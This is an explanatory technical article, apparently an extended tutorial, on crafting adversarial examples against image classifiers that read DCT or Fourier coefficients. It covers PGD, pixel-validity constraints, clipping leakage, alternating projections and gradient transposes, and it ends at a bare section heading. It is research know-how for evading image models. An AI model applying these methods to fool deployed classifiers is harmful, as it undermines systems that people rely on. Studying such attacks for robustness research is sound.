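# Adversarial attacks on models that read frequency coefficients, and how gradients reach the pixels

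## What does a frequency-domain model read, and what counts as a valid image?

A frequency-domain model is a neural network that takes the coefficients of a frequency transform as input instead of an image's pixels. Each coefficient is a number that gives the strength of one wave pattern in the image or in a small block of it. Most image models read pixels, and research on attacks developed around those models, so this section defines the terms of that research before describing the transforms.

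### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the attacker's task as finding, for an image $x$ and a wrong label $t$, the smallest change $\delta$ such that the classifier assigns $t$ to $x+\delta$ and $x+\delta$ is still a valid image. They assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights and can therefore compute its gradients. Attackers who can only query a model can often get around this requirement by training a substitute, attacking it, and using the result on the original model.

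"Smallest" needs a measure. Two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

A limit of ε on the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than ε. A limit on the ℓ2 norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them. Neither norm matches human perception very well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

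The usual way to search within such a limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, $\theta$ its weights, $y$ the correct label, $\alpha$ the step size and $S$ the set of permitted changes. The attacker computes how the loss varies with each pixel, moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies $\Pi$, which moves the result to the nearest point of the permitted set. For an ℓ∞ limit, $\Pi$ clips each pixel's change to at most ε in either direction. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. For an ℓ2 limit, the step follows the gradient divided by its length, as in *Defending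 Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), and $\Pi$ shrinks the total change if its length exceeds the limit.

PGD can get stuck in a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, which suggests that a few restarts reach about the highest loss a gradient-based attack can find. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

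The formula takes the gradient with respect to $x$, and it is easy to miss that the attacker chooses what $x$ is. If the network's input is an array of coefficients, the most obvious code will update and clip those coefficients without using pixels at all.

### The cosine and Fourier transforms

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes a block of pixels as a sum of cosine patterns. Zhou, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *FrequencyFormer*, give it in matrix form. For an $N\times N$ block $X$, the coefficients are

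$$Y=CXC^{\mathsf T},\qquad C_{k,i}=w_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi(2i+1)k}{2N}\Big),$$

with $w_0=\sqrt{1/N}$ and $w_k=\sqrt{2/N}$ for $k>0$. The JPEG image format uses $N=8$. Written out for that case, as Park and Johnson (2022), in *RGB no more*, have it, each coefficient is

$$Y_{u,v}=w_u w_v\sum_{a=0}^{7}\sum_{b=0}^{7}X_{a,b}\,\cos\frac{(2a+1)u\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{(2b+1)v\pi}{16},$$

where $X_{a,b}$ is the pixel in row $a$ and column $b$ of the block, $w_0=\sqrt{1/8}$, and every other $w$ is $1/2$. Sixty-four pixels go in and sixty-four coefficients come out. The one at $u=v=0$, the DC coefficient, is eight times the block's average value. The other 63, the AC coefficients, measure ripples of increasing fineness across and down the block.

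The weights $w_k$ make the transform orthonormal. If $x$ is the vector of a block's pixels and $T$ is the matrix of the whole transform, then $T^{\mathsf T}T=I$. The transpose is therefore the inverse, and the transform preserves length, since $\|Tx\|_2^2=x^{\mathsf T}T^{\mathsf T}Tx=\|x\|_2^2$. For example, raising every pixel of an 8×8 block by 1 is a change of length $\sqrt{64}=8$. In coefficients, the same change adds 8 to the DC term and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so its length is still 8.

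The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) uses complex exponentials where the DCT uses cosines. For an image $I$ of height $H$ and width $W$, Qian, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fourier Intrinsic Network*, define it as

$$F_{p,q}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{HW}}\sum_{r=0}^{H-1}\sum_{c=0}^{W-1}\exp\!\Big[-2\pi i\Big(\frac{pr}{H}+\frac{qc}{W}\Big)\Big]\,I_{r,c}.$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are the row and column of a pixel, $p$ and $q$ are the frequency indices, and $i$ is the square root of −1.

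With the factor $1/\sqrt{HW}$ in front, the transform is unitary, the complex counterpart of orthonormal. Common software libraries omit this factor from the forward transform by default, which multiplies lengths by $\sqrt{HW}$. The coefficients are complex, so an image of $HW$ pixels gives $2HW$ real numbers, which cannot all vary freely.

### What JPEG does, and why a model might skip part of it

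Coefficients are attractive as an input largely because so many images already exist in that form. A JPEG encoder works as follows.

1. It converts red, green and blue values to one brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (Cb and Cr).
2. It usually halves the height and width of the colour channels, since people see fine detail in colour poorly.
3. It subtracts 128 from every value, so that 0 to 255 becomes −128 to 127.
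4. It cuts each channel into 8×8 blocks and applies the DCT to each block.
5. It divides each coefficient by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds to the nearest whole number.
6. It reads the 64 whole numbers in a zigzag from low frequency to high and shortens the runs of zeros.
7. It packs the result with a Huffman code, which gives frequent symbols short codes.

A decoder reverses the encoding steps. Shrinking the colour channels and rounding permanently lose information, but the other steps are reversible if the arithmetic is precise enough. Rounding causes little visible change because the DCT concentrates most of a typical block's energy (the sum of squares) in a few coefficients. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that even in a block that straddles a sharp edge, which should be a hard case, the four lowest-frequency coefficients hold 83.1% of the energy and the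 lowest sixteen hold 92.4%.

When a network reads coefficients instead of pixels, the decoder can stop once it has unpacked the whole numbers and multiplied them by the table. For one block with 32 symbols, Park and Johnson count 224 operations if decoding stops at the coefficients and 1,813 if it continues to pixels, a saving of 87.6%. The input is also half the size because the colour channels are reduced. A 224×224 image has 75,264 coefficients, compared with 150,528 red, green and blue values.

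Earlier attempts used convolutional networks, which were awkward to convert because their first layers assume a full-sized grid of pixels. In *CNNs for JPEGs*, dos Santos, Sebe and Almeida (2023) examined the best-known of these, a family of altered ResNet-50 networks from 2018, and found that the extra computation from the alterations outweighed the time saved in decoding. Park and Johnson instead chose the vision transformer, which first cuts its input into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Because JPEG already divides the image into squares, they only had to change the first layer. Their models group the blocks that belong to a 16×16 patch and merge them into a larger DCT, which raised accuracy from 74.6% to 76.5% in the bigger of their two sizes.

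They trained both sizes, Ti (tiny) and S (small), on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, along with equivalent models that read pixels. The speeds below are in images per second on one graphics processor and cover the whole pipeline, including data loading.

| Model | Input | Training speed | Inference speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | pixels | 493.8 | 638.0 | 74.1% |
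| JPEG-Ti | DCT | 687.6 (+39.2%) | 752.3 (+17.9%) | 75.1% |
| ViT-S | pixels | 352.1 | 610.5 | 76.5% |
| JPEG-S | DCT | 360.5 (+2.4%) | 711.1 (+16.5%) | 76.5% |
| ViT-S, mixed precision | pixels | 489.0 | 644.2 | 75.6% |
| JPEG-S, mixed precision | DCT | 665.8 (+36.2%) | 711.8 (+10.5%) | 75.8% |

Accuracy held up, and the gain in speed depends on where the bottleneck lies. JPEG-S in ordinary precision trained barely faster because the network could process only about 364 images a second, while the loader could supply 825. Mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic with shorter numbers, sped up the network, so faster loading made more difference to training speed. The figures also depend on Park and Johnson's rewriting of the random crops, flips and colour shifts normally used in training, so that they act on coefficients directly. When they instead converted to pixels for that step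 and back, as earlier work had done, the mixed-precision model fell to 372.3 images a second, slower than its pixel-reading counterpart.

Later systems have extended the idea with mixed results. Srinivasan, Shakibapour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Single-Image Super-Resolution in the JPEG Compressed Domain*, reused Park and Johnson's code to enlarge images. Training ran 2.5 times faster, but on a test set of only five images, the enlarged images scored 29.35 decibels against 35.11 for the pixel version, which means nearly four times the squared error. Recognition seems to tolerate the switch better than restoration does. Zhou and colleagues moved the DCT onto a chip beside the camera sensor and truncated it, keeping, for instance, only 14 of the 64 coefficients in each 8×8 brightness block. The smallest version of the chip sends 1,176 numbers per image instead of 150,528, a 128-fold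 reduction, and accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 dataset drops from 95.23% to 92.89% with a tiny transformer at 8-bit precision. *FLM* (2026) trains a language model to predict quantised DCT coefficients for image compression. *CoPE-VideoLM* (2026) applies the wider principle of skipping the decoder to video, and its model reads motion vectors and residuals for most frames.

### Layers of validity

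Carlini and Wagner require $x+\delta$ to be a valid image, and the difficulty with coefficients starts with this condition. Here, a valid image is an array of pixels that the real system would accept, which involves several requirements.

The outermost constraint on a valid image is its pixel range. If pixels run from 0 to 1, every perturbed pixel $x_i+\delta_i$ must lie between 0 and 1, which is called a box constraint in optimisation. An attacker can clip after each step, as PGD does. Carlini and Wagner instead search over a new variable $w$ and set each pixel to $\tfrac12(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which always stays in that range.

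An ordinary 8-bit image allows only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most early work ignored this, which hardly matters for large changes. With a limit of 0.1, about 25 levels out of 255, rounding the finished image rarely spoils the attack. Carlini and Wagner's attacks made much smaller changes. On ImageNet, they could fool a classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, and rounding can undo changes that small. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images anyway and reported success rates only for the rounded versions. When rounding broke an attack, a greedy search that changed one pixel at a time always repaired it.

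Some systems accept only binary images, in which every pixel is either black (0) or white (1). An ℓ∞ limit below 1 rules out any change to such an image, so an attacker has to consider how many pixels to flip and where.

The last layer consists of domain rules that constrain many pixels together. A chip layout, for example, can be drawn as a binary image, but its shapes have to keep a minimum distance from one another, among other rules, so a stray pixel between two wires may make the design illegal. A detector that screens these drawings for likely manufacturing faults may well read DCT coefficients, but an attack on it still has to respect the spacing. Clipping and rounding don't enforce such rules, so the attacker has to restrict the changes to ones that keep the layout legal.

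### Two attackers

All of these layers are statements about pixels. Whether they bind an attacker depends on what the attacker hands over.

An image attacker supplies an image, and the system computes the coefficients itself. *HAFI-VLM* (2026), a model that answers questions about pictures, works this way. It converts red, green and blue values to brightness and colour, then applies an 8×8 DCT. The camera chip of Zhou and colleagues is another example, because its image comes from the sensor. An attacker can use altered coefficients against such a system only after finding a valid image that produces them.

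A coefficient attacker supplies the coefficients, most realistically in a JPEG file. In the interchange format of the JPEG standard (CCITT, 1992), the file carries the quantised coefficients and the quantisation tables needed to read them, so the attacker controls both. The attacker must now satisfy the constraints of the file format, chiefly that each coefficient is a whole number times its table entry. An ordinary decoder computes the inverse DCT, adds 128 back, and only then clamps pixels to between 0 and 255 (ISO/IEC, 1993). A model that reads coefficients straight from the file stops before the clamp, so the limit on pixel values may no longer apply.

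Suppose the file gives a block a DC coefficient of 1,600 and sets the other 63 coefficients to zero. The inverse transform makes every pixel $1600/8+128=328$, the clamp reduces that to 255, and a person sees white. A block computed from white 8-bit pixels has a DC coefficient of only 1,016. Unless the system checks for this, the model receives 1,600, which no 8-bit image could produce.

The file type alone does not determine whether someone is an image attacker or a coefficient attacker. If the same JPEG is sent to HAFI-VLM, the decoder converts it to clamped pixel values before the model's own DCT runs, so the sender is an image attacker using JPEG. A researcher who edits the coefficient array in memory has assumed a coefficient attacker, and the result applies to a deployed system only if someone outside it can deliver those coefficients.

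## Why can a change to the coefficients fail to give a valid image?

An attacker who must submit an image can use a change to the coefficients only if some valid image has the changed coefficients. Let $x$ be the vector of $n$ pixels, $T$ the transform matrix, and $w$ the change the attacker wants in $Tx$. The attacker must find a pixel change $\delta$ such that $T\delta=w$ and $x+\delta$ is a valid image. Either condition can fail, and which one does depends largely on whether the transform gives fewer coefficients than pixels, the same number, or more.

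### As many coefficients as pixels

The full DCT is orthonormal, so each coefficient change $w$ corresponds to exactly one pixel change, $\delta=T^{\mathsf T}w$. In matrix form, the transform is $Y=CXC^{\mathsf T}$ and its inverse is $X=C^{\mathsf T}YC$. Each coefficient multiplies its own cosine pattern, and the scaled patterns add up to the image. *RobPI* (2026), a paper on defending prediction services against malicious clients, gives this sum in full. Any real coefficients $Y$ therefore give real pixels $X$, which can be invalid only if they violate the pixel range, the number format or the rules of the domain.

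The range fails readily, and two pixels are enough to show why. For pixels $a$ and $b$, the orthonormal DCT is

$$c_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad c_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

If pixels run from 0 to 1, the valid two-pixel images fill a square. In coefficients, the same square stands on one corner, and the condition becomes $|c_2|\le\min(c_1,\sqrt2-c_1)$. Pixels (0.95, 0.75) have coefficients (1.202, 0.141), so $c_2$ can be at most 0.212 if $c_1$ stays the same. An attacker who adds 0.2 to $c_2$ gets 0.341, and the inverse transform returns pixels (1.091, 0.609). This image is invalid because the first pixel exceeds 1, the value for white.

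How far one coefficient can change thus depends on the values of the others, so separate limits on each coefficient cannot describe the valid set exactly. The same geometry appears in *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021) for a different transformation, which turns a set defined by separate bounds on each entry into a set of another shape. The attack in *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) runs entirely on DCT coefficients, with a limit on each one based on what people can notice and no constraint on the pixels. The inverse DCT always produces a real-valued array, but nothing in the attack keeps the array's values between black and white.

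### Fewer coefficients than pixels

A truncated transform keeps $k$ of the $n$ coefficients. The inverse transform still needs all $n$, so the attacker has to supply the missing $n-k$, and any choice gives the model the same input. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?*, attacked detectors of manufacturing faults in chip layouts that keep only 32 or 36 of the 10,000 coefficients in each 100×100 block. The missing coefficients are one of their reasons for not editing coefficients. With 32 kept, the real-valued pixel arrays that share one input form a 9,968-dimensional space.

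Setting the missing coefficients to zero is simplest, but it discards the image's fine detail. It is better for the attacker to keep their original values, which gives the image $x+T_k^{\mathsf T}w$. Of all the pixel changes that produce $w$, $T_k^{\mathsf T}w$ has the smallest Euclidean length. The resulting image may still leave the valid range, in which case the attacker can adjust the missing coefficients to try to bring it back. Suppose a model reads only $c_2$ from the pair of pixels, and the attacker wants to raise it to 0.341. Leaving $c_1$ alone gives the invalid pair (1.091, 0.609). Lowering $c_1$ to 1.073 gives (1, 0.517), which is valid and produces the same $c_2$.

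A change to the coefficients can push pixel values outside the valid range. For example, an 8×8 block with a DC coefficient of 1,600 has an average pixel value of 328, which is above the maximum of 255, and changing the other 63 coefficients doesn't affect the average. Binary images are more restrictive because each block has only finitely many valid pixel patterns. An attacker who changes the coefficients in small real-valued steps will almost never reach an array that matches one of these patterns exactly.

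### More coefficients than pixels

With an overcomplete transform, a changed coefficient array may not correspond to any image, even without limits on pixel values. Let $\Psi$ be an $N\times n$ matrix with $N>n$ that turns $n$ pixels into $N$ coefficients without losing information. Pixels can produce a coefficient change $w$ only if $w=\Psi\delta$ for some pixel change $\delta$. Such changes form an $n$-dimensional subspace of an $N$-dimensional space, so most coefficient arrays belong to no image.

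Suppose a model reads three coefficients from two pixels: $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. No pixel change can produce the coefficient change (0, 0, 0.3), because the sum can't rise while both its terms stay the same. The usual way to convert a coefficient change into a pixel change is the pseudo-inverse, $\Psi^+=(\Psi^*\Psi)^{-1}\Psi^*$, where $\Psi$ maps pixels to coefficients and the star means the conjugate transpose. Here it gives the pixel change (0.1, 0.1), which changes the coefficients by (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). That is the closest achievable change, but the sum rises by a third less than intended and the other two coefficients also change. In general, an attacker can test whether a proposed coefficient change $w$ is achievable by checking whether $\Psi\Psi^+w=w$.

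In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) build this condition into an attack that uses a Gabor frame, an overcomplete set of localised waves. They allow a change to the coefficients only if it equals $\Psi\delta$ for some pixel change $\delta$. This doesn't guarantee that the resulting pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so they still clip the finished image to that range.

### The Fourier transform and conjugate symmetry

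Because its coefficients are complex, the DFT is overcomplete by a factor of two when counted in real numbers. The condition for a real image is conjugate symmetry, which Rippel, Snoek and Adams (2015), in *Spectral Representations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe as both necessary and sufficient:

$$F_{p,q}=\overline{F_{(H-p)\bmod H,\;(W-q)\bmod W}}.$$

The bar denotes the complex conjugate, which flips the sign of the imaginary part. Each coefficient determines its mirror partner. In an 8×8 array, the four coefficients at (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4) are their own partners, so they must be real. The other 60 form 30 pairs with two free real numbers each, which makes $4+60=64$ free numbers, as many as there are pixels.

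If an attacker alters coefficients without regard to their partners, the inverse DFT returns complex pixels. The tempting repair is to take the real part. Since the real part of $z$ is $(z+\bar z)/2$, the coefficients of the repaired image are

$$F'_{p,q}=\tfrac12\big(F_{p,q}+\overline{F_{-p,-q}}\big),$$

where negative indices wrap around. Suppose the attacker adds $w$ to one coefficient and leaves its partner alone. After the repair the coefficient has changed by only $w/2$, and the partner has changed by $\bar w/2$. The energy of the change falls from $|w|^2$ to $|w|^2/2$. If the attacker adds an imaginary number to the DC coefficient, the repair removes it completely.

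The same effect occurs when an attack changes phases. The phase of a complex coefficient is its angle, which sets where a wave's crests lie, and its amplitude is its size. *PhaseAT* (Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) trains medical image models on images with adversarially shifted Fourier phases, changing each phase by at most ε and keeping the amplitudes fixed. For a real image, the shifts $\theta$ and $\theta'$ of two partners must be opposite, $\theta'=-\theta$. If they are not, taking the real part shifts the phase by $(\theta-\theta')/2$ and multiplies the amplitude by $|\cos((\theta+\theta')/2)|$. Shifting only one member of a pair by one radian therefore shifts the phase by half a radian and lowers the amplitude, which was supposed to stay fixed, by 12%.

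Sharshar and colleagues avoid this problem, at least in exact arithmetic, by starting from zero shifts and computing the gradient through the real image. Partner coefficients then get gradients of equal size and opposite sign, so every update keeps their shifts opposite. Independent random starting shifts would break this pattern.

The protection disappears when the gradient stops at the coefficients. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that the fast gradient sign method and PGD break the symmetry when applied to a full spectrogram, the grid of Fourier coefficients that some audio models take as input. This is probably because partner coefficients feed different weights in the network and so receive unrelated gradients. A defender can detect the tampering by checking the symmetry, although an attacker who knows of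 the check can evade it with a larger perturbation and more computation.

Truncation can also break the symmetry. Cropping a DFT from eight frequencies to four keeps frequency −2 but removes its partner, +2. In the smaller transform, −2 is its own partner, so its coefficient must be real, but it generally isn't. Rippel and colleagues, who crop spectra inside a network to shrink its internal arrays, add a separate step to correct such cases.

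### What clipping does to the other frequencies

With the ordinary full DCT, the only problem may be that a pixel is out of range, as with the pixels (1.091, 0.609). Clipping the first pixel to 1 fixes the range but changes both coefficients. Transforming (1, 0.609) again gives coefficients (1.137, 0.277). The attacker wanted to add 0.2 to the second coefficient and leave the first alone, but the second is now only 0.135 above its original value and the first is 0.065 below. Nearly a fifth of the energy of the final change is therefore in the first coefficient.

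This happens because clipping acts on individual pixels, and each pixel contributes to every frequency coefficient. Here, clipping subtracts 0.091 from one pixel, which changes each of the two coefficients by $0.091/\sqrt2=0.065$. In an 8×8 block, none of the cosine patterns is zero at any pixel, so clipping one pixel changes all 64 coefficients. Clipping several pixels may happen to cancel some of these changes. An attacker who measures success by feeding the model the edited coefficients (1.202, 0.341) has therefore tested an input that the finished image does not produce.

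*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem with smooth perturbations, which contain mostly low frequencies. Clipping spoiled the smoothness, especially at edges and in finely textured parts of the image. Smooth attacks are also unusually likely to need clipping, because a network's gradient contains a lot of high-frequency detail. Its smoothed version points in a rather different direction, so the attacker has to take a longer step to change the label.

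Clipping can also make the outline of an object in the original image appear in the perturbation. A pixel already at 1 can only get darker, so the clipped perturbation is zero or negative over a bright object. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) tests whether perturbations contain recognisable shapes of their own, so it leaves the images unclipped to avoid this effect.

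An attacker who only wants a valid image that fools the model can ignore leakage. Leakage matters when the attack is supposed to stay within certain frequencies, or when a researcher wants to infer which frequencies a model depends on.

### Clipping at every step

PGD clips the image after each gradient step instead of once at the end. The attacker computes the next gradient from the clipped image, so later steps can make up for what clipping undid. For an ℓ∞ limit in pixels, clipping finds the nearest permitted image, because the limit and the valid pixel range each give every pixel an interval, and PGD clips each pixel to the overlap.

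Other norms need more care. Shrinking a change to fit an ℓ2 limit and then clipping the image to the pixel range gives a permitted image, but the clipped change is usually smaller than the limit allows. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) computes the exact scale that gives the change its intended size after clipping. *Mind the box* (2021) uses the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and projects onto the set of images that satisfy both the limit and the pixel range. Ignoring the pixel range matters most for ℓ1 because the usual limit is large, 12 compared with 0.5 for ℓ2.

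None of this keeps a perturbation within chosen frequencies. To do that, Dabouei and colleagues replace ordinary clipping with a loop that marks out-of-range pixels, blurs the marks with the same low-pass filter that shaped the perturbation, subtracts a multiple of the blurred marks, and repeats until every pixel is in range. Neighbouring pixels share the correction, so the perturbation stays smooth, though it may not be the closest smooth perturbation.

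### Alternating projections and Dykstra's algorithm

A more systematic remedy, the method of alternating projections, treats each requirement as a set of images and projects onto the two sets in turn, repeatedly. Let $A$ contain the images that differ from the original only in permitted frequencies, and let $B$ contain the images whose pixels are in range. Each projection is easy. To project onto $B$, the attacker clips the pixels. To project onto $A$, the attacker transforms the perturbation, sets the forbidden coefficients to zero and inverts the transform. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) applies this frequency mask both during and after the search.

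In the two-pixel example, $A$ is the line $a+b=1.7$, on which $c_1$ keeps its value. Clipping (1.091, 0.609) gives (1, 0.609), and projecting back onto the line gives (1.046, 0.654). Each round halves the excess over 1. After six rounds the excess is less than half an 8-bit level, and the pixels are approaching (1, 0.7).

| | Pixels | Coefficients | Change in coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.950, 0.750 | 1.202, 0.141 | none |
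| Requested | 1.091, 0.609 | 1.202, 0.341 | 0, +0.200 |
| Clipped once | 1.000, 0.609 | 1.137, 0.277 | −0.065, +0.135 |
| Limit of alternating projections | 1.000, 0.700 | 1.202, 0.212 | 0, +0.071 |

Keeping the first coefficient fixed limits the second's rise to 0.071, about half of what clipping allowed. The attacker could have reached the same point by scaling down the whole perturbation until it fitted. In a real image, this fails if the perturbation would brighten even one pixel that is already white, because the only scale that fits is then zero.

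Alternating projections converge to a common point when both sets are closed and convex and they intersect. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. $A$ and $B$ are both closed and convex, and they always intersect because the original image lies in both. Convergence is no longer guaranteed if the attacker also requires whole-number pixels, binary pixels or legal chip spacing, because none of these constraints defines a convex set.

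The common point the method reaches may not be the nearest one to the attacker's starting point. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the square from −1 to 1 in each direction and the line through (0, 1) and (1, 0). Starting from (−2, −1), projection onto the square gives (−1, −1), and projection onto the line then gives (½, ½). That point is in both sets, so the method stops. Projecting onto the line first would have reached the nearest common point, (0, 1), in one step.

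Dykstra's algorithm corrects this by remembering what each projection removed and adding it back before projecting onto the same set again. Starting from $b_0=z$ and $p_0=q_0=0$, each round computes

$$a_k=P_A(b_{k-1}+p_{k-1}),\qquad p_k=b_{k-1}+p_{k-1}-a_k,$$
$$b_k=P_B(a_k+q_{k-1}),\qquad q_k=a_k+q_{k-1}-b_k.$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two projections. Adding up the equations shows that $z=b_k+p_k+q_k$ after every round. The correction $p_k$ points straight out of $A$, and $q_k$ points straight out of $B$. If the points and corrections settle at a limit $x^*$, the displacement $z-x^*$ is the sum of an outward direction from each set, which is the condition for $x^*$ to be the common point nearest $z$. Alternating projections discard the corrections, so their limit need not satisfy this condition. The two methods take the same steps when both sets are lines, planes or their higher-dimensional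 equivalents. A pixel range is not such a set, although the two methods happen to take the same steps in the two-pixel example.

Attack research already uses both methods. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses Dykstra's algorithm to satisfy two convex constraints at once. *The best defense is a good offense* (2017) perturbs lists of class probabilities, alternating between subtracting the perturbation's average and clipping. Two to five rounds bring each list's sum within a thousandth of 1. On an image, subtracting the average would keep the DC coefficient fixed.

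Dykstra's algorithm can stall, repeating the same points for many rounds while only the corrections change. *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm* (Vestini and Kempf, 2025) gives an example with a box and a line where the algorithm makes no progress until round 16, and derives a formula for skipping the stall when the sets have flat sides. A program that stops as soon as the image stops changing could stop during a stall, at a point that is not in both sets. In the line-and-square case, long stalls come from starting points far outside the square, so small attack steps should seldom cause them. Neither method guarantees a point in both sets after finitely many rounds, so an attacker should finish with a clip, which will leak very little if the rounds have nearly converged.

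### Changing the variables

The attacker can also choose variables for which an out-of-range pixel is impossible. Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution does this for the range alone. Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, build in the perturbation limit as well. If pixel $i$ must lie between 0 and 1 and within $\Delta$ of its original value, its permitted interval runs from $\max(0,x_i-\Delta)$ to $\min(1,x_i+\Delta)$. Call the interval's centre $x_i^*$ and its half-width $\Delta_i^*$. The attacker sets

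$$\hat x_i=x_i^*+\Delta_i^*\tanh(r_i)$$

and searches over $r$, which can take any value. For a pixel at 0.95 and a limit of 0.1, the interval runs from 0.85 to 1, so the centre is 0.925 and the half-width 0.075. The search starts at the centres of the intervals, so its first image already differs slightly from the original wherever a pixel is near black or white. Giving a pixel a limit of zero freezes it.

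Addad and colleagues illustrate the benefit of avoiding clipping with one picture of a guitar, which the attacker wants classified as a potpie without changing any pixel by more than 4 levels out of 255. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 95% confidence in the potpie label, but this fell to 88% after clipping to the limit. The clipping-free attack reached 96%. On a set of 1,000 images saved as 8-bit files, the clipping-free attack made one classifier give the chosen wrong label 97.6% of the time at the same limit.

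A drawback of the substitution is that the gradient with respect to $r_i$ shrinks towards zero near the ends of each interval, where tanh flattens out. The substitution also works only for constraints that give each pixel its own interval. It can't hold a frequency fixed, because tanh is nonlinear and acts on each pixel separately, so a change confined to one frequency in $r$ generally spreads over many in the image.

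## How does a fixed transform layer carry the gradient back to the pixels?

Clipping, alternating projections and the tanh substitution all act on pixels, so the attacker needs to know how the loss changes with each pixel. Backpropagating through a model that reads coefficients gives the gradient only with respect to those coefficients. The attacker therefore adds the transform to the front of the model as a fixed transform layer, whose weights are the transform's constants and never change. The enlarged network takes pixels as input and computes the coefficients from them, so every coefficient array that reaches the rest of the model comes from an actual array of pixels.

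### The transpose rule

Let $x$ hold the pixels, let $z=Tx$ hold the coefficients, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. Raising pixel $i$ by a small amount $h$ changes coefficient $k$ by $T_{k,i}h$, which changes the loss by $g_kT_{k,i}h$. Adding up over the coefficients gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=\sum_k T_{k,i}\,g_k,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_xL=T^{\mathsf T}g.$$

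The pixel gradient is therefore the transpose of the transform applied to the coefficient gradient. This is exact, because the transform is linear.

Neural-network software applies the same rule at every layer. *A tutorial on automatic differentiation with complex numbers* (Krämer, 2024) describes the backward pass as transposed linearisation, in which the software approximates each step by a linear map at the current input, then applies the transposes of those maps in reverse order. For most layers, the software has to save values from the forward pass because the linear approximation depends on the input, but it can save nothing for a transform layer because $T$ is the same for every image.

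If the transform is orthonormal, its transpose is its inverse, so the pixel gradient is the inverse transform of the coefficient gradient. For a pixel block $X$ with coefficients $Y=CXC^{\mathsf T}$ and coefficient gradient $G$, the pixel gradient is $C^{\mathsf T}GC$. Qian and colleagues give the corresponding rule for the unitary DFT.

The two-pixel DCT, with $c_1=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $c_2=(a-b)/\sqrt2$, shows the rule at work. Suppose the coefficient gradient is (0.3, −0.4). Then

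$$\nabla_xL=\Big(\frac{0.3-0.4}{\sqrt2},\;\frac{0.3+0.4}{\sqrt2}\Big)=(-0.071,\;0.495).$$

Raising the first pixel raises both coefficients equally, and the loss falls slightly because −0.4 is larger in magnitude than 0.3. Raising the second pixel raises $c_1$ and lowers $c_2$, and both changes increase the loss. The coefficient gradient and the pixel gradient both have length 0.5 because an orthonormal transform preserves length.

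Many programs leave out the weights that make the DCT orthonormal. The transform is then $T=DQ$, where $Q$ is orthonormal and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that multiplies coefficient $k$ by $d_k$. The pixel gradient becomes $Q^{\mathsf T}Dg$, which scales each coefficient's gradient by $d_k$ and then applies the orthonormal inverse. The inverse of $T$ divides by $d_k$ instead, so it no longer equals the transpose.

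For example, Liu and colleagues use an unweighted DCT on 100×100 blocks. The factor $d_k$ is 100 for the DC coefficient, 70.7 for patterns that vary along only one axis, and 50 for all the others. Passing $g$ through the inverse DCT would make the contributions of these three groups too small by factors of 10,000, 5,000 and 2,500. PGD's sign step cancels a common factor but not these differences, so the DC pattern would get a quarter of its proper weight relative to most other patterns. The differences don't arise with the unnormalised DFT, because all its coefficients share the factor $\sqrt{HW}$. Automatic differentiation applies the true transpose in either case, so only hand-written gradients can contain this error.

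### What truncation does to the gradient

A truncated transform keeps $k$ rows of $T$, which form a smaller matrix $T_k$, and the pixel gradient is $T_k^{\mathsf T}g$. If the two-pixel model reads only $c_1$, the gradient (0.3) becomes (0.212, 0.212) in pixels. The two entries are equal because the model's output depends only on the sum of the two pixels.

The pixel gradient is a weighted sum of the patterns the transform keeps. If the transform keeps 32 coefficients from a 100×100 block, the gradient is a weighted sum of 32 smooth waves and has no component along the discarded patterns.

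The finished perturbation may still contain frequencies that the model never reads. PGD's ℓ∞ step replaces each pixel's gradient with its sign, which turns a smooth wave into a square one. For the lowest-frequency non-constant cosine across eight pixels, 18% of the square wave's energy falls in higher-frequency patterns. A truncated model may discard all of these, so the spectrum of a perturbation does not reliably show which frequencies the attacked model reads.

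### Writing the block DCT as a convolution

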